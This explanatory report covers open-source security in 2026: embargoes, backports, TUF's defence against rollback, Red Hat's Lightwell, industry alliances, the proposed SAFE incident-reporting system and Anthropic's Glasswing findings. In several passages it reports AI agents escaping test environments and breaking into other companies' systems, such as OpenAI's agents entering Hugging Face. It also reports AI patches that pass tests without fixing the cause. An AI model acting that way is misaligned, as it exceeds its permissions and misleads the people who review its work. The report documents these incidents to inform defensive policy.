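From the fourth step on, attackers can read the description and compare the two versions, and anyone who has not reached the sixth step is still exposed.

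Red Hat shares details of an embargoed flaw only with the people it needs for the fix. It prefers embargoes of less than 30 days, though it also follows terms set by outside researchers. If the flaw leaks early, Red Hat immediately publishes what it knows so customers can at least judge the risk.

Embargoes also make work for maintainers, who have to keep the flaw secret and meet a deadline, often without pay. Socket's *libxml2 maintainer ends embargoed vulnerability reports* describes how the volunteer behind libxml2, a library that major operating systems use to read XML files, stopped accepting embargoed reports. Bressers (2026), who hosts a podcast on open-source security, says curl's maintainers planned to take no security reports in July 2026 because they were burnt out. Someone who finds a flaw in such a project has to wait, publish it or find somebody else to write the fix.

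### Users who cannot simply upgrade

Suppose a bank's payment program uses version 5.3.17 of a Java library, and the maintainers fix a flaw only in version 7. Since version 5 they have renamed some functions and removed others. To get a one-line fix, the bank would have to rewrite parts of its program and retest all of it.

The bank may not have chosen the library. Marušák (2026) explains in *Manage Java transitive dependencies with Lightwell rebuilds* that Java developers can easily update the packages they picked, but often struggle to update the hundreds of libraries those packages need. If the bank's reporting package works only with version 5, the bank can't move to version 7 until the reporting package does. Large companies have this problem many times over. According to The Stack's *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos*, Julio Guijarro, a chief technology officer at Red Hat, described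 customers with hundreds of copies of the same library in different versions.

A backport is a fix rewritten for an older version. The fix in version 7 might call a function that the maintainers added in version 6. An engineer who backports it to 5.3.17 has to write a substitute for that function, look for the same mistake in code that version 7 no longer contains, and run the old version's tests. The bank can then install the backport without changing its own program.

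Red Hat has long backported patches for Linux. In 2023, it described doing this for code that was five to ten years old or older, across three or four major releases at a time. Each backport is another chance to make a mistake, and if the original fix is incomplete, as llama.cpp's first overflow fix was, the backports will probably be incomplete too.

### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose heron-tools 2.1 has the flaw and version 2.2 fixes it. Lakeside signed both, and the signature on 2.1 remains valid because nobody has changed the file. In a rollback attack, an attacker who controls a download server could answer every request for the newest version with 2.1. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting the same files so that users never learn of a newer version. Checking each package's signature prevents neither attack, because a valid signature doesn't show whether the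 package is current.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for update systems that also sign information about which files are current. According to API Evangelist, TUF starts from the assumption that the server distributing the software will eventually be compromised. It therefore divides the signing among four roles with separate keys. Each project chooses its own expiry dates and numbers of keys, so the ones below are examples.

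| Role | What its keys sign | Expires after | Signatures required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | 1 year | 3 of 5, from keys kept offline |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each package | 3 months | 2 of 3, from keys kept offline |
| Snapshot | The number of the current targets list | 1 week | 1, from a key on the server |
| Timestamp | The number and hash of the current snapshot | 1 day | 1, from a key on the server |

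#### A rollback, step by step

On the morning of April 10, a user's machine checks for updates and receives timestamp 100, snapshot 30 and targets list 12, which includes heron-tools 2.2. It stores these numbers. That afternoon, an attacker takes over the download server but doesn't get any keys. The attacker has kept a complete set of files with genuine signatures from March 20, before the fix. The set contains timestamp 79, snapshot 27 and targets list 11, in which 2.1 is the newest version.

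- If the attacker serves the whole old set, the machine sees that 79 is lower than 100 and rejects it.
- If the attacker combines the current timestamp with the old snapshot, the machine rejects the snapshot because timestamp 100 contains the number and hash of snapshot 30.
- If the attacker keeps serving the current set to hide later fixes, the machine accepts it until timestamp 100 expires on April 11. After that, it reports an error.
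- A new machine has no remembered numbers, but it also rejects the old set because timestamp 79 expired on March 21.

The new machine needs a correct clock and a genuine copy of the root file to start from. Both machines also need an installer that stops when there is an error. According to its specification, The Update Framework (TUF) reports errors but leaves the response to the update system. An installer that showed a warning and continued would lose most of the protection.

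Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regularly renewed signatures "heartbeats" and describes them as by far the most controversial part of TUF, because they address a fairly narrow threat. They also create work for the operator, since users can't update if the server fails to renew its timestamp. For security fixes, though, the threat seems important enough to justify the extra work, because an attacker who can withhold a fix from users can keep exploiting a flaw that everyone else has fixed.

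#### Stolen keys

A thief who copied both keys from the server could hide new versions until the targets list expired, but could not add a malicious package, because that takes two of the three targets keys. If the thief also got two of those, three of the five root key holders could sign a new root file to replace the stolen keys.

The Update Framework also describes a fast-forward attack, in which the attacker raises the version numbers far above their real values. If the user's machine accepted a timestamp numbered one billion, it would then reject the genuine timestamp 101 as a rollback. Replacing the stolen keys through the root file fixes this, because the machine then discards its stored version numbers.

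#### PyPI's unfinished adoption

In 2020, the Python community accepted PEP 458, a plan for PyPI to adopt TUF. By 2025, PyPI had not deployed TUF, and pip, Python's standard installer, did not check TUF's files. Users who check a Sigstore attestation on a PyPI package already rely on TUF indirectly, because Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own public keys.

The plan would protect users if someone tampered with a mirror, a server that holds a copy of PyPI's packages. It would not have stopped the attack on LiteLLM, because PyPI's own servers would have signed a package list that included the versions uploaded with the stolen token. A second proposal, PEP 480, would let developers sign with their own keys, but the community had not accepted it by 2025.

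TUF also leaves the choice of version to the user. If Lakeside keeps version 2.1 available, a user who has pinned it will still receive it and will need a backport of the fix.

### Lightwell

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat now sell backports for open-source libraries outside their own products. On May 28, 2026, IBM (2026) announced Project Lightwell as a $5 billion commitment with more than 20,000 engineers. Eleven financial companies, including JPMorganChase, Visa and Goldman Sachs, were early adopters. The announcement does not include a period for the spending, so the yearly budget is unclear.

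Ashesh Badani, Red Hat's chief product officer, told The Stack that the project began when customers with access to Anthropic's Mythos model started to wonder how exposed they were. Red Hat first offered help with the software it already distributed, but the customers wanted help with every open-source package they used.

#### How a repair is made

A customer reports a flaw in a particular version of a package. Red Hat judges how serious it is and whether it affects that version, writes a fix or backport, and discusses it with the upstream project. It then builds the corrected package on its own machines and signs it (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

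AI agents do much of the sorting and writing. Máirín Duffy, a Red Hat engineer, told Bressers that the agents handle routine work and pass difficult cases to human experts. Engineers also review what the agents produce and adjust the system. Duffy gave no figures for how often the agents' fixes are wrong or how many a person examines before release.

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it fixes the flaw. Bressers, who used to write security patches at Red Hat, recalled maintainers rejecting some he had thought correct because they wanted to solve the problem differently. Duffy worries that if a customer installs one fix and the project adopts another, the customer is then running a fork, a separate version that somebody has to maintain.

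Customers download the packages with their usual build tools. Red Hat's *Get started* (2026) gives the example of `5.3.17.rhlw-00001`, the first Lightwell build with security patches for version 5.3.17. The next fix would produce `5.3.17.rhlw-00002`. A person can tell from the number which build is newer, but the first build's signature stays valid, so the customer's tools still need some protection against rollback.

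Red Hat lists the build standard as SLSA level 3, which TanStack's build platform did not reach. It offers the packages in two repositories. Remediated contains the backports, and Validated contains signed rebuilds of upstream versions without added fixes, for customers who only want to know where a package came from.

#### Two subscriptions

Lightwell Network, on sale since July 8, gives customers access to the finished packages. Red Hat's *Scope of Coverage* says that Red Hat decides which flaws to fix and doesn't help customers install the patches. FOSS Force's *Lightwell* (2026) compares Lightwell Network with a service from TuxCare, which has supported outdated software for years.

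Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier costs more and lets customers report a flaw under embargo and request a fix for the version they run. Red Hat plans to deliver the fix to the whole network during the embargo and send it upstream afterwards. The Clearinghouse was open only to financial companies at first. It became generally available on October 6, and any enterprise can now sign up, according to *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act* (Rudra, 2026).

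#### Counting packages and flaws

Red Hat launched the service in July with more than 6,500 signed packages and expected the catalogue to grow to millions. In August, IBM put the total at over 8,000 "package versions". If the launch figure also counted versions, ten old versions of one library would have counted as ten packages. The August total covers "validated and remediated" versions, so it may also include rebuilds without a fix.

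The catalogue then included fixes for 64 previously undisclosed flaws. By October, IBM had reported more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries. Pogorelec (2026), in *Java library vulnerabilities*, notes that the companies did not name the libraries or publish CVE numbers, severity ratings or a time frame.

An embargo justifies withholding names, but not the number of critical flaws, which would be of no use to an attacker. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the 400 are mostly dangerous or mostly minor, and IBM calls them "vulnerabilities" in one part of its announcement and "bugs" in another.

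It is also unclear who found the flaws. In July, Duffy said that customers were bringing their findings to Red Hat, which was scanning its own products but mostly not these outside libraries. The October announcement credits Lightwell with finding the flaws. Red Hat may have started scanning more widely in between, or the total may include flaws that customers found.

#### How much of it covers AI libraries?

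IBM's Lightwell project has probably done very little for AI frameworks so far. IBM's May announcement included them in the project's scope, but the only large result it has reported is in Java, and people mainly use PyTorch, Transformers and vLLM as Python packages. *Lightwell* (2026), IBM's product page, describes Java as the initial focus and Python's PyPI as a planned expansion. Rudra also placed Python on the roadmap in October.

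Red Hat's documents suggest that Python support is further along. The July catalogue included some Python packages, and the instructions list working addresses for Python repositories. Python coverage therefore probably exists but is limited. None of the announcements lists PyTorch, Transformers, vLLM or llama.cpp among the repaired packages. Red Hat includes the first three in a package index for its AI platform, but that is a separate product.

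Backports may also be less useful for AI libraries than for banking software. A new model often needs a recent version of Transformers or vLLM, so people who run new models have to upgrade anyway. A company that has built a product around one older model has more use for a backport.

### What a head start is worth

The case for delivering fixes under embargo depends on how quickly attackers can exploit a published flaw. Suppose the number of unpatched machines halves every 30 days after a fix comes out, so the share still open to attack after *t* days is ½ to the power *t*/30. If a company can make it halve every 5 days instead, the share is ½ to the power *t*/5. On day 14, this reduces the share from 72 percent to 14 percent.

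| Exploit arrives on | Unpatched machines halve every 30 days | Unpatched machines halve every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 14 | 72% open | 14% open |
| Day 1 | 98% open | 87% open |

Patching six times as fast protects another 58 percent of the machines against an exploit that takes two weeks to arrive, but only another 11 percent against one that arrives the next day. Against next-day exploits, it helps much more to start patching before attackers know about the flaw. If customers receive the fix 14 days before publication and the exploit arrives a day after publication, they have 15 days to patch. By then, 12.5 percent of their machines are still unpatched at the faster rate and 71 percent at the slower rate, so a head start does little for a company that patches slowly.

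Everyone else starts patching on the day of publication. Suppose 1,000 machines run the library, 200 of them belong to paying members, and the number of unpatched machines halves every 5 days in both groups. Suppose also that an exploit appears the day after publication. With immediate publication, 871 machines are still unpatched that day. With the 14-day head start, 721 are, of which 25 belong to members and 696 to others. The members gain a great deal, and the others are no worse off on the day of the exploit than with immediate publication.

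This changes if an attacker obtains the fix from a member and has a working exploit on the fifth day of the embargo. Half of the members' 200 machines would still be unpatched, as would all 800 others, leaving 900 vulnerable. That is more than with immediate publication, and the owners of the 800 would have no public fix to install. An attacker might also find the flaw independently, as the duplicate reports to the Linux kernel's maintainers suggest.

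A leak becomes more likely as more companies join, so an embargo is harder to keep among hundreds of companies than among eleven banks. Red Hat supplies members with source code as well as finished packages, so anyone with access to a member's systems could compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

Real patching is also less regular than in this example, and some machines never receive a fix. The evidence on exploit speed is mixed, since VulnCheck found little change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month. Embargoed delivery makes the most sense for flaws that attackers are likely to exploit within days, and less sense for the hundreds of others that they may never use.

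### Who gets the fix first

In *Security and Vendor response*, an article for the British open-technology organisation OpenUK, Saini accepts that the reasoning behind embargoed delivery is "not obviously wrong". But Saini objects that companies now fix software for paying customers first, even though everyone relies on it, and that the public comes to depend on this arrangement. Premium subscribers also influence which packages Red Hat fixes, so a library that matters mostly to hospitals or volunteers could wait a long time.

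Red Hat's Guijarro answers that users can pay for support or wait for the upstream fix, as they can with Linux. The comparison works well for flaws that are already public but is weaker for embargoed ones. Under Red Hat's usual embargo rules, the details and the fix become public at the same moment, but a Lightwell member can install the fix while other users don't yet know they need one.

IBM and Red Hat also offer Lightwell free to more than 185 research universities and 100 non-profit organisations and think tanks. This partly answers the complaint about money, but the recipients are all in the United States and do not include the volunteers who maintain the libraries.

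#### Fixes ahead of upstream

The companies' main reply is their "upstream-always" policy of submitting every applicable fix to the original project. Red Hat has a commercial reason to follow it, because if the project never accepts a fix, Red Hat has to add it to each new version itself. Badani told The Stack that the company does not want to own forks while it waits for slow maintainers.

Red Hat submits fixes to the current version of a project, so users of an older version such as 5.3.17 who aren't customers would still have to upgrade or backport the fix themselves. Overworked maintainers may also take months to review a fix, or reject it.

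According to The Stack, it is hard to say how long non-members will have to wait for fixes, because Red Hat wants to balance its customers' need for time against the risk of attacks while also answering to regulators. Saini proposes measuring two things that would help settle the argument: how long a fix takes to reach the public project after a member receives it, and what share of findings reach the public project at all. No vendor had published either figure when Saini wrote. Red Hat must have the dates for its own fixes, and could publish the average delay without revealing any flaw.

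#### One company as the point of trust

A Lightwell customer relies on Red Hat to choose which flaws to fix, write the fixes, build the packages and sign them. An attacker who got into that process could send malicious code with a valid signature to many banks at once. The attack on Red Hat's npm packages in May, which began with one compromised GitHub account, shows that the company's publishing systems can be breached. Its store of unpublished flaws would also attract attackers.

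Red Hat customers receive the source code, a list of components and signed provenance with each package, so they could inspect the changes themselves. Many of them, however, subscribe because they lack the staff to do that. Upstream maintainers would be good reviewers, but under an embargo they may see the final fix only after members have installed it.

Chainguard's *The Maintainer of Last Resort* proposes a neutral body that would fork a package when its maintainers can't fix it in time, and publish a build that everyone can verify. Chainguard sells a competing service, so it has an interest in the outcome. Outsiders could check the fix, but they would still have to trust whoever ran the body during the embargo.

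### What the EU requires companies to report

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law adopted in 2024, limits how long a manufacturer can keep some flaws to itself. Its reporting duties apply from September 11, 2026, to companies that sell products with software in the EU, including products already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send:

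- an early warning within 24 hours;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Reports on severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

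An embargo can therefore continue while nobody is exploiting the flaw. The Act does not require a company to report every flaw it discovers, so the 400 Java flaws would not have to be reported unless attackers were using them. Once a manufacturer knows of an attack, it can no longer keep the flaw within a group of paying members, although the authorities can withhold details from wider circulation for security reasons.

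Volunteers who publish software without a commercial purpose do not have these duties. Foundations and similar organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter ones.

From December 11, 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product must also report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. This would turn part of Red Hat's upstream policy into a legal duty for companies that sell software in the EU. But the Act sets no fixed deadline for sharing the fix, so it remains unclear how long non-members may have to wait.

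## The alliances formed in 2026 and what they have delivered

*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, within about two months, companies and foundations announced at least five projects to secure open-source software, the first being Lightwell. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have also started programmes. The programmes differ a good deal in what they share, although their announcements sound alike.

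Suppose a bank runs an AI scanner on heron-tools, Lakeside's invented package, and finds a flaw. The bank could publish the scanner (a tool), tell others about the flaw (a finding), or write a fix and give it away (repair work). If an attacker had already used the flaw against it, the bank could also describe the attack to help others prepare (an incident report). Publishing the scanner requires little trust. Sharing a finding is riskier, because anyone who hears of the flaw before the fix is ready could exploit it. An incident report could help somebody sue the bank.

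| Body | Started | What it shares | With whom | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF | 2020 | Tools and standards | Anyone | Linux Foundation |
| Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | 2024 | Guidance | Anyone | Member companies |
| Project Glasswing | April 2026 | Access to AI models, and findings | Partners get the models, maintainers get the findings | Anthropic |
| Trusted Access for Cyber, and Daybreak | First half of 2026 | Access to AI models and tools | Approved defenders and partner companies | OpenAI |
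| Athena | June 2026 | Repair work | Companies that use open-source software | Chainguard |
| OSERA | June 2026 | Repair work | Financial companies | FINOS, part of the Linux Foundation |
| Akrites | June 2026 | Findings and repair work | Members and maintainers | Linux Foundation |
| Gold Eagle | July 2026 | Findings and repair work (planned) | Open-source projects and operators of critical infrastructure | US government |
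| Open Secure AI Alliance | July 2026 | Tools, and incident reports (proposed) | Anyone gets the tools, members would report incidents | Nvidia, then the Linux Foundation |

The two older bodies, OpenSSF and CoSAI, mainly publish specifications and guidance for others to use. OpenSSF maintains SLSA and the model signing format. It took over an earlier programme that the Linux Foundation set up in 2014 after the Heartbleed bug, according to TechRadar's *Ubuntu publisher, Samsung, Huawei join major open-source security initiative*. CoSAI's guidance includes the principles for AI agents described in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles*. These principles call for agents to have only the permissions that a particular purpose requires and for companies to record everything an agent does.

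Glasswing and the two OpenAI programmes are closer to customer programmes than to alliances, because a single company decides who can join each one. Glasswing started with twelve large partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme into three tiers.

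Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, told Poireault that Athena came about because banks had used advanced AI models to find flaws they were not equipped to fix.

Many companies belong to several of these bodies. Red Hat sells Lightwell with IBM, belongs to Akrites and the Open Secure AI Alliance, and takes part in OpenAI's Daybreak partner programme. Adding up the membership lists would therefore greatly exaggerate how many companies are helping.

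### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, a week after OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The alliance's stated aim is to give defenders open models and tools that they can inspect and run on their own machines. *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that nearly 40 companies took part at first. Eight days later, Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* reported more than 120 members, including newcomers Amazon and Visa.

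The Linux Foundation took over the alliance from Nvidia in early September, as described in Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*. That month, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, one of the alliance's main contributors. Without the move, Nvidia would have run the alliance and owned the largest model hub.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were missing at the launch, and Muncaster could not find out why. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* gives a later and much longer list of partners, which still includes none of them. All three support Akrites, so they are evidently willing to work with competitors on open-source security. The alliance's political message may have put them off. In its launch text, the alliance urges regulators to treat open models as defensive assets and warns against blanket restrictions on them, while all three companies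 sell access to closed models.

#### The tools

Nvidia's launch text names six main contributions:

- NOOA, an Nvidia research framework meant to make an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace;
- safetensors, from Hugging Face;
- Lightwell's signed patches, from IBM and Red Hat;
- SPIFFE/SPIRE, a system to which the computer maker HPE contributes and which gives programs and agents identities that others can check cryptographically;
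- MDASH, a Microsoft system in which several AI agents look for flaws, argue about them and try to prove that they are exploitable;
- Grok Build, a coding agent from SpaceXAI.

Only NOOA is described as new. Hugging Face had moved safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation in April, and IBM had announced Lightwell in May, so the alliance did not create either one. Lightwell is also a paid service.

Nvidia's statement that safetensors offers "guarantees of no remote code execution" is true of a correct loader reading the format, but not of every library that uses the format. FlexTok, for example, passed a safetensors file's metadata to a tool that could call any function.

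In August, members added more tools. Visa published a program that helps teams find and repair flaws, and Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for stating exactly what an agent may do. Uber published parts of a monitoring system that it uses on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

Nvidia also signs "agent skills", sets of instructions that an agent can load for a task. It says defenders therefore know exactly what a skill does, where it came from and whether anyone has modified it. A signature can establish a skill's origin and whether it has been modified. Users depend on Nvidia's scan and written description to know what the skill does, and either could be wrong.

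Neither announcement gives the number of flaws these tools have helped find or fix. Some of the tools may be very good, and putting them in one place could help a small security team choose among them. But most members seem to have built their tools separately, so the alliance deserves limited credit for them so far.

### A shared record of AI incidents

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed new system for reporting security incidents that involve AI. Staff of Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members drafted the proposal, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for public comment on August 4.

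The approach is based on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots confidentially report mistakes and near accidents. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares an agent's harness to an aircraft's flight recorder. The harness is the software that gives a model its tools and can monitor everything the model does.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft invites AI developers, companies that use models, cloud providers, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Government agencies could observe but would have no control. Members would report when an AI system:

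- enters or exploits someone else's system without permission;
- exposes confidential information;
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

They would also report certain near misses and keep the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it had. Under the draft, "[i]ntent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so an operator who believed the agent was working in a simulation would still have to report the event.

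| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers whose data may credibly have been exposed |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary account, where security and legal limits allow |
| 90 days | Reports on its repairs |

These deadlines would have done little to speed up the response to the Hugging Face break-in. If the deadline had run from July 20, when OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible, its confidential report would have been due on July 24, eleven days after the attack ended. The rule on near misses might have helped more, because a report on the agents' misuse of OpenAI's internal software store in late June could have warned others two weeks before the break-in. That depends on whether SAFE would have counted the episode as a near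 miss and whether OpenAI had joined.

#### Who would want to report?

SAFE would look for failures that recur across the confidential reports and publish advice, tests and detection rules based on those failures. The Linux Foundation stresses that the purpose is to learn and that no single vendor should control the findings.

Axios notes that the proposal has no safe harbour to protect companies that disclose damaging details. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes a clause under which "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and concludes that a company suing over an incident could demand the evidence the member had kept. NASA, by contrast, removes names before a report enters its database.

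CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* argues that SAFE will succeed only if confidential reports lead to public lessons and the system wins wider legitimacy. In it, a pilot describes misunderstanding a radio call, clipping the corner of controlled airspace and filing a report with NASA. Such reports are useful because small errors are much more common than accidents, but a company has little reason to report a small error voluntarily if the record could later be used against it in court.

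Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people want to share. That is encouraging, though Nvidia helped write the draft. Cybersecurity Dive points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped test environments and broken into other companies' systems, were not members of the alliance. A voluntary system would miss the incidents that prompted it unless those two companies joined. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments.

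### One channel for findings

Akrites deals with flaws in ordinary open-source software, including the libraries on which AI programs depend. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on June 25 with backing from 19 organisations, among them Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and two large banks. According to *Linux Foundation launches Akrites to fix open source flaws* (Lagonsin, 2026), it is meant to act as a shared response team and give maintainers a single channel for serious flaws.

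Akrites mainly aims to reduce duplicate work. In May, Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, said repeated reports had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Akrites gives the example of a popular library that receives five different descriptions of one flaw from five people in a week. If each report takes two hours to check, merging them before they reach the maintainer saves eight hours. Merging saves no time if the five people don't use Akrites, and many researchers have never heard of it.

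Akrites also promises to act as "maintainer of last resort". The open-source security specialist David A. Wheeler stressed, on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026), that this applies only where a critical package has no active maintainer. Other fixes go to the original project on its maintainers' terms. This respects the maintainers, but it doesn't cover the common case of a project whose only maintainer is active but months behind.

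In the same Openwall thread, Albert Veli worried that Akrites would duplicate the "distros" list, a private mailing list where makers of Linux and similar systems already prepare fixes together. Another reply disputed the comparison. Veli's worry about fragmentation seems reasonable even if the two differ. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used library can now report it to the maintainers, the distros list, Akrites or a commercial service such as Lightwell, and may soon be able to report it to the US government. Unless these bodies share information, they will recreate the duplicates that Akrites was set up to remove.

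It is too early to judge most of these bodies by results. Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle do not appear to have published counts of the flaws they have fixed. In early September, Poireault described Gold Eagle's clearinghouse, where companies and agencies would exchange information about flaws, as still to come.

### What Glasswing's ledger shows

Anthropic publishes far more about Project Glasswing than the other programmes publish about their work. It records the details of a flaw in a document and at first publishes only the document's hash, in a public ledger. Once the affected software project has had time to fix the flaw, Anthropic publishes the document, and anyone can check it against the hash.

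A match shows that Anthropic has not changed the details since it published the hash, but it is not evidence that the flaw is real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) and the dashboard itself show that the date beside each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date Anthropic computed the hash.

On that dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software as of November 2:

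| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reports to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that projects have fixed | 629 |

The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects. The table leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own products. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the count excludes flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco fix quietly in their own software.

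#### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck judged the same data harshly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, only 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared on November 11.

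The difference between 217 and 629 comes from what each number counts. Cornelißen explains that 629 covers every reported flaw for which a project has released a fix, even if the maintainers never replied to Anthropic, while only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The choice of total matters even more:

| Fixes counted | As a share of all candidates | As a share of reports to maintainers |
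|---|---|---|
| 217, from the ledger | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 629, from the dashboard | 1.7% | 12.4% |

The share of reported flaws that have been fixed, 12.4 percent, is the fairest measure of repair, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported. That share is still low, but it has doubled since May 22, when projects had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 percent, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The number of reports has tripled over the same period, so Garrity is probably wrong that fixes have stalled. The ledger's "fixed" label seems to lag behind what projects have released.

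The ledger marks more than 1,650 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so Garrity is also wrong to take the increase as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic held them back. Flaws that were already known fall under "withdrawn", which has 419 entries. The duplicates are still awkward for Anthropic, because it admits that many had already gone out as reports, so some maintainers must have received the same bug more than once.

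#### How good are the reports?

The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed. The confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that a project is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could rarely reach them. The firms reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and they did not review most of the reports that maintainers received.

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that lets maintainers sign up to have their project's code scanned and receive unreviewed reports. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company launched it because its staff and partners had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities.

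curl's results show what this can mean for a maintainer. By early November, Daniel Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic and published his assessment of 34. He rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine left to assess. So about three-quarters of the reports he had decided on were wrong. Garrity uses this to question the 94.2 percent, but that figure describes findings that a security firm had reviewed, so the two don't contradict each other. curl may also be a hard case, since people have been searching it for flaws for years.

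Severity ratings are another weakness. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Sorting reports by Claude's rating therefore does little to help maintainers decide which to handle first.

#### What the flaws were worth

VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs from 2026 to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and knew of attacks on only two. This is weak evidence for Garrity's conclusion that the danger was exaggerated, because most of the reported flaws are still secret and attackers have had little chance to use them. The programme has also worked if a project fixes a flaw and nobody ever exploits it. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen notes, and ends its criticism with an advertisement for its products.

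Some of the published flaws were serious. One in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, let an attacker forge certificates and so convincingly fake a bank's website, according to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*.

The visible benefit for open AI models is small. The CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard concern projects such as the Linux kernel, OpenSSL, LibreOffice and Wireshark, and none concerns PyTorch, Transformers, vLLM or llama.cpp. Anthropic may have reported flaws in those four that are still under embargo. Anyone who runs a model on Linux also benefits from a safer kernel.

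### Why repair lags behind discovery

Anthropic reports that language models found fewer than 20 percent of the flaws in the academic test CyberGym at the start of 2025 and more than 85 percent in 2026. The number of people who can check and repair flaws has not grown at a similar rate. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly, and that a serious flaw takes about two weeks to repair on average.

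The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, including $2.5 million from Amazon's cloud business. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the whole sum would employ about 62 people for a year, or one for every eleven projects that received Glasswing reports. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also set aside $35 million for organisations that help maintainers, but in Claude credits, which can't be used to pay volunteers.

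The Atlantic Council would rather see support go to established efforts, such as Google's OSS-Fuzz, which has tested critical projects automatically since 2016. It also wants AI companies to publish more about what they find in other people's code. About two months after announcing its models' new abilities, Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of the ledger's 1,611 entries.

AI could write more of the fixes, but few of its patches succeeded in a recent test on difficult flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. Some patches closed only part of the flaw, and some passed the tests without removing the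 cause. The sample was small and deliberately hard, and newer models may do better. Even so, maintainers still have to review AI-written patches, and reviewing one that passes every test but misses the cause may take longer than writing a good one.

curl has chosen to lower the cost of each report. Since October 26, it has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public. Its maintainers no longer have to keep minor flaws secret or coordinate a release date for them, and other people can help to check them. The drawback is that attackers can read the reports too.

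#### Paying for what everyone can use

A company that uses a library gets its fixes whether or not it helped pay for them, so each company has some reason to let others do the work. Akrites invites organisations that contribute engineers or money, and Lightwell gives paying members their fixes early. Early access is a strong incentive, but only because everyone else has to wait for the same fixes.

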